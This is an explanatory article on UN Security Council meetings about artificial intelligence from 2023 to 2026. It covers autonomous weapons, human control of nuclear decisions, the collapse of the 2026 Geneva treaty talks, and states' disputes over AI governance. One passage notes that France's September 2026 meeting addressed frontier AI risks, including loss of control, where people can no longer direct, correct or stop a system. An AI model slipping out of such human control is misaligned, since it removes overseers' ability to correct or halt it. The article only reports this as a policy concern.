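# UN Security Council meetings on artificial intelligence since 2024

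## How artificial intelligence comes before the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2023. It has returned to the subject several times since, mainly during the Council presidencies of the United States in December 2024, the Republic of Korea in September 2025 and France in September 2026. At these meetings, states have disagreed over which decisions in war humans must make, over who should make rules for AI and whether the Council has any part in it, and over whether the most advanced systems themselves threaten peace.

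Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, and it may then impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. It does this by resolution, which needs nine votes and which any permanent member can veto by voting against it. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, which carries less weight than a resolution. The president reads the statement out once all fifteen members have agreed to it, so any member, permanent or elected, can block it.

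Thematic meetings, which deal with a subject rather than a particular conflict, usually end with speeches only. They are easy to call because the member holding the Council's presidency can choose some of the month's subjects. The presidency changes every month, following the English alphabetical order of the members' names, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025). Getting fifteen governments to agree on a text is much harder, and the permanent members do not even agree that the Council should deal with AI. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, judges that a dedicated agenda item or subsidiary body on AI would require a degree of consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. The formal AI meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all took place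 under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". Each depended on the presiding member wanting it, and the next president was free to leave the subject alone.

### One meeting from start to finish

The Korean debate of September 2025 shows the usual steps. A presidency normally builds its month around one or two "signature events", and AI was Korea's. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a forecast of 29 August by the independent organisation Security Council Report, described the planned meeting as a briefing, in which invited speakers report and, as a rule, only Council members reply. By 2 September it had become an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. Sangjin Kim, who presented the month's programme to reporters three weeks before the debate, said the presidency planned no outcome document. It wanted an open exchange of views, according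 to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*.

The next step was the concept note, in which a presidency sets out a meeting's purpose and questions. Korea's ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General with a letter (Cha, 2025, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*), and the UN circulated it on 22 September as document S/2025/593. It listed the briefers as Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University. It also required states outside the Council to register online, upload a letter from their ambassador and speak for no more than three minutes, and Korea encouraged them to speak in groups. They would take part under rule 37 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which lets the Council invite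 UN members that do not sit on it. Rule 39 covers other people the Council wants to hear, such as outside experts.

President Lee Jae Myung opened the Council's 10,005th meeting on the afternoon of 24 September, becoming the first Korean president to chair a Council meeting. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the opening. In a few sentences, Lee declared the agenda adopted, proposed inviting everyone on the list of speakers, heard no objection, drew attention to the concept note and gave the floor to Guterres. Bengio, by video link, and Choi spoke next. Lee then made a statement for Korea, resumed the role of Council president and called on the other members. The presidents of Somalia and Slovenia spoke first, then the prime minister of Greece, the British deputy prime minister and the Algerian foreign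 minister. The speakers were this senior partly because world leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly.

After three hours of debate that afternoon, speakers remained on Lee's list, so the chair suspended the meeting until the next day. The United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*, the transcript of 25 September, records António Costa, President of the European Council, as the first speaker and the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross as the last. The chair then suspended the meeting again. The third sitting, on the morning of 26 September, opened with Türkiye and continued through the remaining delegations to Interpol. Pakistan asked for the floor a second time to answer another delegation. The chair adjourned the meeting when no speakers remained, and the United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security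 Council* ends without a vote or an agreed text.

The Republic of Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 83 participants over the three days. That figure includes representatives of international organisations, so the number of states was somewhat lower. Even at three minutes each, 83 statements would take more than four hours.

### What the presidencies asked

For the meeting of 19 December 2024, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired, the United States had circulated a concept note of its own. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four of its questions, in substance these:

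- How can the international community ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly?
- How can it govern AI in a way that contributes to peace and security and also narrows digital divides?
- What more can states do to identify and reduce the risks, while avoiding a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation and keep the benefits from developing countries?
- What more can they do to put safeguards on military uses?

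Korea's four questions, nine months later, were different in one respect that matters for the rest of the story:

- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
- How can the Security Council help to ensure that AI is applied responsibly and in line with international law, for instance in peace operations and early warning?
- What are the most urgent risks of misuse, and how can the Council address them with its tools and mandates?
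- How can the Council reinforce the work on AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere?

Three of the four Korean questions mention the Council, while none of the four American ones do. In the note, Cha also argued for the Council's involvement, saying that misuse of AI could affect crises, peace operations and the monitoring of weapons proliferation, all of which are Council business, and that the Council could draw attention to risks outside the scope of other UN processes. The Korean wording was not neutral, because Russia had told the 2024 meeting that the Council was not an appropriate place to consider AI at all, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records.

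France narrowed the subject again with a meeting on 23 September 2026, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The four invited speakers were Bengio and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A French diplomatic source had told reporters on 14 September to expect a Council meeting on AI the following week, amid growing worry about the most advanced systems, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil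 de sécurité de l’ONU* (2026).

Two months later the Council held an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows that Guterres spent much of his speech on AI, although the debate's theme was wider. The alphabetical rotation of the presidency had by then reached Latvia, whose foreign minister had promised at the Korean debate that Latvia would bring AI forward once it joined the Council.

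### The meetings since 2023

Members who do not hold the presidency can also raise a subject through an Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting called by one or more members, with no official record or formal outcome. It is named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. Such a meeting can also help prepare for a formal one. Greece, France and Korea convened one on AI in April 2025; Korea brought the subject to the full Council that September, and France did so a year later. Greece's prime minister said at the Korean debate that it built on the April meeting.

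| Date | Convener | Format | Subject and briefers | Formal outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | High-level briefing (S/PV.9381) | First formal meeting on AI; Guterres among the briefers | None | Security Council Report |
| 19 December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula | AI, hate speech and disinformation | Not possible in this format | Security Council Report |
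| 17 May 2024 | Switzerland | Arria-formula | Science for peace and security | Not possible in this format | Security Council Report |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Briefing | Impact of scientific developments on peace and security | Presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 | Security Council Report |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | High-level briefing (S/PV.9821) | AI; Guterres, Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | None | United Nations |
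| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France, Republic of Korea | Arria-formula | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for peace and security | Not possible in this format | Security Council Report |
| 24–26 September 2025 | Republic of Korea | High-level open debate (S/PV.10005) | AI; Guterres, Bengio, Choi | None | United Nations |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing | Risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models; Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | None reported | 尚 and 谭 |
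| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, by rotation of the presidency | Open debate | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change; Guterres | None reported | Xinhua |

The number of these meetings that were "on AI" depends on who is counting. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the Korean debate as the third, after those of July 2023 and December 2024, and leaves out the October 2024 briefing because it dealt with science in general. By that count, the French meeting was the fourth. Members also held a closed-format dialogue on practical uses of AI on 2 September 2026. Before it took up AI, the Council discussed technology and peacekeeping in August 2021 and technology and security in May 2022.

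### What the Council has put in writing

The one presidential statement in the table is about science. Switzerland drafted it and secured its adoption during the Swiss presidency in October 2024. The Council recognised in the statement that science, technology and innovation can speed up the UN's work on peace, development and human rights, and committed itself to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effects on international peace and security. Switzerland's representative said in the 2025 debate that the purpose was to identify early where the Council needs to act. AI falls within that commitment, though only as one scientific advance among many.

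The Council has also included technology in texts on other subjects. In a presidential statement of May 2021, it committed itself to using new technologies to give peacekeepers a better picture of their surroundings. Technology was more contentious in a text on terrorism. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, members met on terrorism and were set to adopt their first presidential statement on the subject in five years. Militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms was among the meeting's expected themes. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a reprint of UN News coverage, talks before the meeting were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology.

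These meetings have produced no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI. Security Council Report's August 2025 list of the Council's documents on AI consisted of the Swiss statement and the records of two meetings. The Korean debate added a third record, and the reports of the 2026 meetings contain no sign of an agreed text.

### The texts that speakers cite

States have reached most of their UN agreements on AI in the General Assembly, where all member states have a vote and resolutions are recommendations. Speakers in the Security Council frequently cite these resolutions, often by number.

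The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024, was an American initiative on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. Resolution 78/311, led by China, followed in July and deals with helping countries build their own AI capacity. Each sponsor then set up a "group of friends" to promote its theme, the United States with Morocco and China with Zambia. Both resolutions mainly concern development. In resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, which the Netherlands and South Korea drafted, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to AI in the military domain, and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. At the committee stage, 165 states voted for it, two voted against and six abstained. Russia was the only Security Council member to vote against it.

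World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a general programme for reforming international cooperation. In the Compact, they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which states discuss how to respond. An advisory body that Guterres appointed had recommended both, but decided against proposing an international AI agency for the time being.

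The Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 regionally balanced members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year it presents a report to the Dialogue, which meets alternately in Geneva and New York. The Panel has no comparable link to the Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation finds that the Council has created no systematic way to draw on the UN's new work on AI. Bengio, by then co-chair of the Panel, addressed the Council in September 2026, but as a guest at a meeting that France had chosen to hold.

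## Human control over weapons and nuclear decisions

Governments that disagree about most other questions in these meetings agree that humans must stay in control of AI in war. They often mean different things by it, because "human control" can refer to at least three parts of military decision-making:

- The decision to fire a nuclear weapon. A rule about this means that a person gives the order and that no machine can give it instead.
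- The warning, analysis and advice that come before that decision. These belong to nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns and directs its nuclear forces and orders them to fire. Software could classify a sensor signal as a missile, for example, or rank the possible responses. A leader might keep the sole right to give the order and still act on a false alarm from an AI system, with only minutes to check it.
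- The selection and attack of targets in conventional war. Software may propose targets to an officer, who decides whether to strike. A lethal autonomous weapons system goes further: once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an exact definition.

Guterres has made requests about all of these, and his wording changed between December 2024 and November 2026.

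### Nuclear weapons

Guterres made his broadest demand first. He called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and said that "we must avoid it at all costs", according to the official record of the American meeting, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). Taken literally, this rules out AI in warning and analysis as well as in the launch decision. Guterres did not say what counts as integration, and a ban on all AI in nuclear forces would also cover software that schedules maintenance. None of the five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, endorsed the demand in their statements that day.

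Two of them did report a more limited understanding between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping, who had met in Lima the month before. Blinken told the Council that the two leaders had affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said they had affirmed that nuclear weapons "must be under the control of humans". Fu's version sounds wider, since it concerns the weapons and not only the decision to use them. However, he spoke in Chinese and the Council's record gives a translation, so the difference may come from the translator.

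Blinken listed the affirmation among the ground rules that the United States was helping to set for governments, just after guidelines on military AI that nearly 60 governments had accepted. Fu presented it as part of a Chinese–American dialogue on AI, in which both leaders had also called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military uses. Neither speaker mentioned AI in early warning or any way to check that the other side complied.

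In September 2025 Guterres asked for something close to the Biden–Xi formula. Until states eliminate nuclear weapons, he said, any decision on their use "must rest with humans, not machines", according to the United Nations transcript. His request applies to every nuclear-armed state, whereas Biden and Xi had spoken only for their own two. It is also much easier for governments to accept than the 2024 demand, because it leaves them free to use AI at every step before the order. In the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister came closer to addressing those earlier steps when he called generative AI in nuclear command and control a significant threat where humans are too little involved.

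Guterres warned again on 24 November 2026 about the potential integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems, which he called a recipe for catastrophe, Xinhua reported. He repeated that human beings alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. His reference to these systems showed that he was also worried about early warning and communications, but only his statement about the decision gave states a rule they could follow. A government could disregard his wider warning by using AI to detect missiles and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

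### Targets in conventional war

In December 2024, Guterres said that AI was eroding human control over the use of force, and that militaries had reportedly already used algorithms in life-and-death decisions, from assessing intelligence to selecting targets. He repeated an earlier call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and asked for "new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons systems by 2026". This wording allows for a treaty that bans some weapons and restricts others.

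He also said that no country should design, develop, deploy or use military AI that violates international law, and that this included "relying on AI to select or engage targets autonomously". Because of the word "or", a program that picked targets on its own would break this standard even if a soldier then fired the weapon.

In a September 2025 speech, Guterres called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "operating without human control", with a "legally binding instrument by next year". Governments could describe quite different arrangements as human control. Someone might set the area and hours in which a weapon may attack and then leave it alone, or might watch a screen with a few seconds to cancel each strike. Guterres also said that states must preserve human control and judgement in every use of force, which would extend to software that proposes targets, but he proposed the treaty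 and its deadline only for the weapons.

The Secretary-General told the Council that his 2025 report under resolution 79/239 (A/80/78) recommends that states start "a dedicated and inclusive process" on other military uses of AI. The process, for which he set no deadline, would cover software that advises commanders. He also said that military uses need legal reviews, human accountability and strong safeguards against misuse. David Lammy, then the British deputy prime minister, welcomed the report as a chance to build new safeguards, and Greece's prime minister called it a milestone.

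In November 2026 Guterres said that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that both states and non-state armed groups could now obtain such capabilities. He warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He also told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues. His request to states, however, was to urgently launch negotiations on a binding instrument. Xinhua's account of the speech gives no new date for completing it.

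The table sets the main formulas against the three parts of decision-making.

| Formula | Decision to fire a nuclear weapon | AI in nuclear warning, analysis and advice | Selection and attack of conventional targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024: only humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered, for two states | Left open | Left open | UN Security Council |
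| Guterres, December 2024: avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered on a literal reading; "integration" undefined | Left open | UN Security Council |
| Guterres, December 2024: no reliance on AI to select or engage targets autonomously | Not the subject | Not the subject | Covered, including selection alone | UN Security Council |
| Guterres, September 2025: decisions on nuclear use rest with humans | Covered, for all states | Left open | Left open | United Nations |
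| Guterres, September 2025: ban on lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control | Not the subject | Not the subject | Weapons only; "human control" undefined | United Nations |
| Guterres, November 2026: AI in nuclear command, control and communications is a recipe for catastrophe | Covered by a separate demand that humans alone decide | Covered by a warning, without a rule | Not the subject | Xinhua |
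| Guterres, November 2026: launch negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons | Not the subject | Not the subject | Weapons only; content left to negotiators | Xinhua |

### Gaza

At the December 2024 meeting, Slovenia cited Gaza as evidence that the risks were "not speculative or distant". Its representative said that, according to reports, AI was being used to identify targets there, particularly in densely populated residential areas, and that this had resulted in significant numbers of civilian casualties. She did not name the reports, the software or the army using it. Israel was not a Council member, and the only guests that day were the expert briefers, so it could not respond at the meeting.

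If Slovenia's description is right, the case falls outside most of the formulas. A tool that identifies targets for people to attack is not a lethal autonomous weapon, so a treaty banning such weapons would not cover it. Guterres's 2024 standard on autonomous selection might apply, depending on how closely officers examined each proposal before approving it. An officer who approves a long list after barely looking at it has in practice handed much of the judgement to the tool, despite being formally in control.

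Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, returned to the subject in 2025, saying that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for the military use of new technologies. She cited an expert's warning that militaries might use autonomous technology to reduce or deflect human responsibility for decisions. According to *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, the United Nations press summary of the debate, she also said that algorithms, armed drones and robots have no conscience: "We cannot appeal to their mercy." Her objection would hold even if autonomous weapons became more accurate than soldiers, because there would still be no one who could choose to show mercy.

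### India and Pakistan

On 24 September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that in that year's conflict between India and Pakistan, "one nuclear armed state" had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions and high-speed, dual-capable cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition circles over an area until it attacks a target, and a dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Asif did not say outright which country he meant. India did not speak at the meeting, so his account went unanswered there.

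Asif said the conflict showed that AI makes force politically and practically easier to use, "compresses decision time" and so leaves less room for diplomacy, and mixes cyber, physical and information attacks in unpredictable ways. He did not explain how the munitions had chosen their targets or what part AI had played in the missiles. With some loitering munitions, a human operator decides whether to attack, and a fast missile shortens the time to respond whether or not it contains any AI. His example is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of speed between nuclear powers than of AI's contribution.

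The point about time still shows a weakness in the nuclear formulas: they reserve the decision to humans, but can be satisfied even when a leader has no time to question what the system reports. A government that sees a dual-capable missile approaching may not know whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. If AI speeds up the attack or the analysis of it, the leader may have only a few minutes to decide on a reply. Asif's proposed remedies included a ban on applications without "meaningful human control" and communication between states about the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Such communication would do more to address shortened decision time than a rule about who gives the order.

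### Binding rules or further talks

The states that wanted binding rules did not all want the same ones. In 2024, Ecuador asked for a binding framework on the design and use of lethal autonomous systems, so that states develop them ethically and in accordance with international law. This is closer to regulation than to a complete ban. Algeria wanted a framework against any misuse of military AI that violates international law, and wanted it "not tomorrow, not next year, but now". Its ambassador cited the draft UN convention against cybercrime, which states had approved that year in a committee chaired by Algeria, as proof that governments can still agree on such things. In 2025, Algeria's foreign minister added that the decision to use lethal force must be strictly human. Portugal's president supported Guterres's proposed treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and called human control a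 moral, ethical and legal responsibility that no one should delegate.

France and Japan preferred to rely on the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Japan said in 2024 that the group should continue to play a central role. France said that humans must always bear ultimate responsibility for the decision to use force, and it wanted the group's work to lead to an international instrument. But at the meeting where Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, France said that the group's work must continue beyond 2026. France also objected to handing life-and-death decisions to weapons operating "without any human control", a narrower category than weapons with too little human control.

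At the 2024 meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said it was "still premature" to discuss even rules for responsible behaviour on weapons that use AI, because the Geneva group had not yet agreed on basic terminology. Russia repeated the point about terminology in 2025. The objection is partly reasonable, since a treaty has to define what it bans. But negotiators often settle definitions while they draft, and in a group that works by consensus, a government can keep the terminology unsettled by withholding its agreement.

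Russia accepts human control as a principle. At the French meeting of September 2026, its deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI begins with ensuring human control over how it functions, 尚 and 谭 reported. He then said that each state should decide on such controls itself. Two armies could then apply quite different standards and both claim to keep humans in control, which supporters of a treaty want to prevent.

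### What became of the 2026 deadline

Outside the Council, Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2026, describing them as "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, he urged world leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters).

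The 2026 deadline depended on the weapons convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* quotes a video message in which Guterres asked delegates to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapon systems". The instrument was to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as he had also proposed in 2024. A year before the conference, he had asked the Council for a concluded treaty by 2026, but with six weeks of the year left he was asking for a step towards talks. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) also reports that he urged delegates to "seize this moment" and prevent the use and spread of the weapons.

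Most of the states present seem to have wanted a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. If all of them were parties to the convention, they would make up about three-quarters of its 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted states to negotiate the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

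The convention works by consensus, however, so a single objection can block a decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the talks failed just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of a binding treaty. The two accounts are compatible, since Russia may have held out longest among several opponents. Andreas Ziegler, a professor of international law at Lausanne, calls the result a "minimal consensus" in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

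The conference adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The states that opposed a treaty in Geneva have therefore lost very little. They have agreed to help write a text, and as long as the group works by consensus, they can object again when it decides whether the text should be binding. Supporters of a treaty have secured continued drafting and two more years to persuade these states.

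Three days after the talks ended, the Security Council held its debate on conflict resolution and technological change. Guterres told members that unregulated AI posed three risks to peace: its use on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. He argued that parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace. He said the race was already causing tension over the minerals, energy and water that AI requires. He also renewed his call for treaty negotiations, which the Geneva conference had just declined to open.

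He also said the Council had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. He had made nearly the same appeal in December 2024, when he asked members to lead by example. By then the Council had a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Global Issues reports that the group first met on 18 November, during the Geneva conference.

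Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the deadline he set. The expert group's recommendation is due in 2028, under his successor.

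## Who should make the rules, and whether the Council has a role

A government can want international rules for AI without wanting the Security Council to help make or enforce them, though speakers in these debates often treat the two questions as one. Russia, for example, accepts UN agreements on AI but wants to keep the Council out of them. A government might also want the General Assembly to write the rules and the Council to enforce them, since the Assembly can only recommend norms, while the Council can bind every member state and impose sanctions on those that disobey.

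| State and year | International rules on AI? | A part for the Council? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Yes | Yes, to help set, update and eventually enforce them | UN Security Council |
| United States, 2025 | No centralised control by international bodies | Offered none in rule-making | United Nations |
| China, 2024 | Yes, mainly through the UN | Did not specify | UN Security Council |
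| China, 2025 | Yes, by broad consensus | "Indispensable", with examples from peacekeeping and terrorism | United Nations |
| Russia, 2025 | Yes in principle, by universal agreement between states | No | United Nations |
| Slovenia, 2024 | Yes | Yes, alongside the General Assembly | UN Security Council |
| France, 2025 | Yes, in a common framework | Yes, on matters already within its mandate | United Nations |
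| Poland, 2025 | Yes | Yes, to lead on rules for armed conflict and enforce limits | United Nations |

### Two American answers

Blinken told the Council in December 2024 that it had adapted before, to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that its members now had to grapple with AI. He said they should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", according to the UN Security Council's record. Setting and updating norms can consist largely of talk, but enforcing them could mean sanctions, and Blinken said only that enforcement should come "eventually". He proposed no resolution or new body.

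The rules he listed as American achievements had mostly come from outside the UN. The United States was making rules with companies and partners, and offering the Council a role later. American companies had promised to build tools such as watermarks to help users recognise AI-generated content, and the Group of Seven had turned such promises into a code of conduct for developers. The United States, the European Union and nine other countries had signed a treaty on AI and human rights, and a network of national AI safety institutes had started work the month before.

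Nine months later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Donald Trump, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over how the world governs AI. The quotation is from the United Nations' press summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Kratsios argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He wanted to rely instead on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the sovereignty of nations. For national security uses, he promised to meet the standards of American law and did not mention international standards.

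This is a reversal on rule-making by international bodies, but the two men were much closer on American leadership. Blinken said that the United States, as the home of the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI develops. Kratsios wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard" and described a programme to export complete packages of it so that allies could build their own systems. A country that bought such a package would probably also adopt many of its technical standards, although no international body had agreed them. Kratsios did not single out the Council, where the United States can already veto any binding decision it dislikes. The United States rejected international controls again in September 2026, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

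### China's case for the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued in 2024 that the UN should become the "main channel" for governing AI because it is the most universal and representative organisation of governments. He said China opposed "small cliques" of countries that write rules for others. He also objected to "small enclaves with high walls", meaning barriers that keep technology from some countries.

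Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, repeated this in 2025 when he criticised "high fences around a small yard". Biden's officials had used almost the same words to describe their limits on technology exports to China. Beijing's principle also serves its interests, because UN rules guaranteeing equal access to technology would give China a stronger case against those limits, and many developing countries would support it.

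Fu had given the Council no particular job in governing AI. Ma called its role in advancing AI governance and managing new kinds of security risk "indispensable", but what he asked of it was modest. He wanted the Council to explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding, and to pay attention to terrorists, extremists and criminal networks that misuse AI. He looked to the wider UN, including the new Panel and Dialogue, for norms and standards.

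China's support for the Council also varies with the subject. When members met in November 2024 to discuss ransomware attacks against hospitals, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums would suit it better, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). China's use of "indispensable" therefore expresses support for discussion and some practical uses, but does not commit it to Council rules on the military AI of major powers.

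### Russia's case against the Council

Russia has made the fullest argument that the Council should leave AI to others. Nebenzia set it out in 2024, and his deputy, Dmitry Polyanskiy, extended it in 2025. The argument rests on four premises, and other members' statements contain a reply to each.

Council members disagree about whether AI as a general subject falls within the Council's mandate. Polyanskiy found it hard to see how a "generic topic" like AI fits a mandate for peace and security. Slovenia argued that the Council has to address the risks of AI because it has the main responsibility for peace, and that it can do so within its existing mandates and country files. In 2025, Guyana gave the most concrete reply, saying that parties were already using AI to evade obligations the Council had imposed, such as sanctions.

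Guyana's point is hard to rebut, since a body that imposes sanctions must consider how people evade them. But it justifies work on particular uses of AI, whereas Russia objects to the subject as a whole. Russia has also accepted technology as Council business before. According to Security Council Report, Russia organised a debate in 2014 on trends in peacekeeping that covered drones. In 2024 it agreed to the Swiss presidential statement on science.

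One objection to a Council role is that its fifteen members, too many of them Western, cannot speak for everyone. Polyanskiy warned that Western states might use their "unnatural overrepresentation" to impose rules that preserve their technological lead. Switzerland had noted in 2024 that countries at the forefront of AI sit on the Council, and concluded that they have a special responsibility. It wanted the Council to encourage an inclusive discussion and contribute its own view to work elsewhere. France said that the Council should act consistently with other UN processes and only where it adds something.

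These replies limit what the Council would do but leave its membership as it is. The voting rules are a better answer to the fear of imposition. Even on a broad count, only six of the fifteen members in September 2025 were Western, three short of the nine votes a resolution needs, and Russia and China can each veto one. Western members can still call meetings and choose the questions without Russia's consent.

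The objection is stronger from states without a seat on the Council. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said that members should not use the Council as "a legislative body" to set rules for everyone else. Brazil has warned that concentrating discussion of AI in the Council would treat it too much as a security matter.

**Inclusive, specialised bodies already exist.** Russia would leave the issue of AI-assisted cyberattacks to the UN's new permanent mechanism on cybersecurity, and weapons to the Geneva expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission. It welcomes the Panel and the Dialogue for other questions. Slovenia replied that the Council's role complements the work of those bodies, and Guyana called the Panel and the Dialogue "good entry points" for the Council to contribute.

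Most of the Council's defenders have in effect conceded Russia's point about who should write general rules. But neither the Geneva group nor the Dialogue can send peacekeepers or run a sanctions regime. In a study, Security Council Report compares cyber threats with small arms, where the work was divided. UN member states agreed on a programme against the illicit trade in small arms in 2001, at a conference convened by the General Assembly. The Council then dealt with the same weapons in particular countries, through arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates. The comparison fits AI less well, because states have no similar programme on military AI that the Council could apply.

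**States have not agreed on basic terms.** Russia considers it premature to take AI to another forum while specialists still disagree on terminology, as it does with autonomous weapons. Switzerland held that existing international law applies fully to AI. If so, the Council can judge an attack by its effects without first defining the software behind it. The Council has acted against terrorism for decades, although UN members have never agreed on a comprehensive definition.

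This works for existing law, but less well for new rules on "responsible" AI. Polyanskiy asked who would decide which uses are responsible. He suspected it would be the countries that attended the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and said most developing countries had not been invited to them.

Russia also accused the United States of hypocrisy. Nebenzia said in 2024 that Washington wanted a system of AI governance that would exempt some industries and states. He pointed out that it had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier, including the facial-recognition firm NtechLab, while promoting a "non-discriminatory" business environment in its Assembly resolution. That may be a reason to distrust American proposals, but not to prefer another forum, since the United States would sit there too. Together, Russia's premises make a fair case against the Council as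 a lawmaker for AI, but they do not show that it should ignore AI in the conflicts, sanctions and missions it already handles.

### Access and a voice

For many developing countries, rules mattered less than access to the technology and a say in how others govern it. Algeria's ambassador said in 2024 that the AI divide was a matter of sovereignty, and asked that developing countries be "equal architects" of cooperation on AI security. In September 2025 his foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave the Council figures for Africa:

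- Internet coverage is 38 per cent, against a world average of more than 68 per cent.
- Ten of the African Union's 55 members have adopted the necessary regulations on information technology.
- The continent has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.

The last figure is the most relevant to AI, because countries with so little computing capacity have to rent it abroad, on terms that foreign companies and governments set. The low number of countries with regulations is a weakness that African governments can correct themselves, as Attaf acknowledged when he called for investment and legislation.

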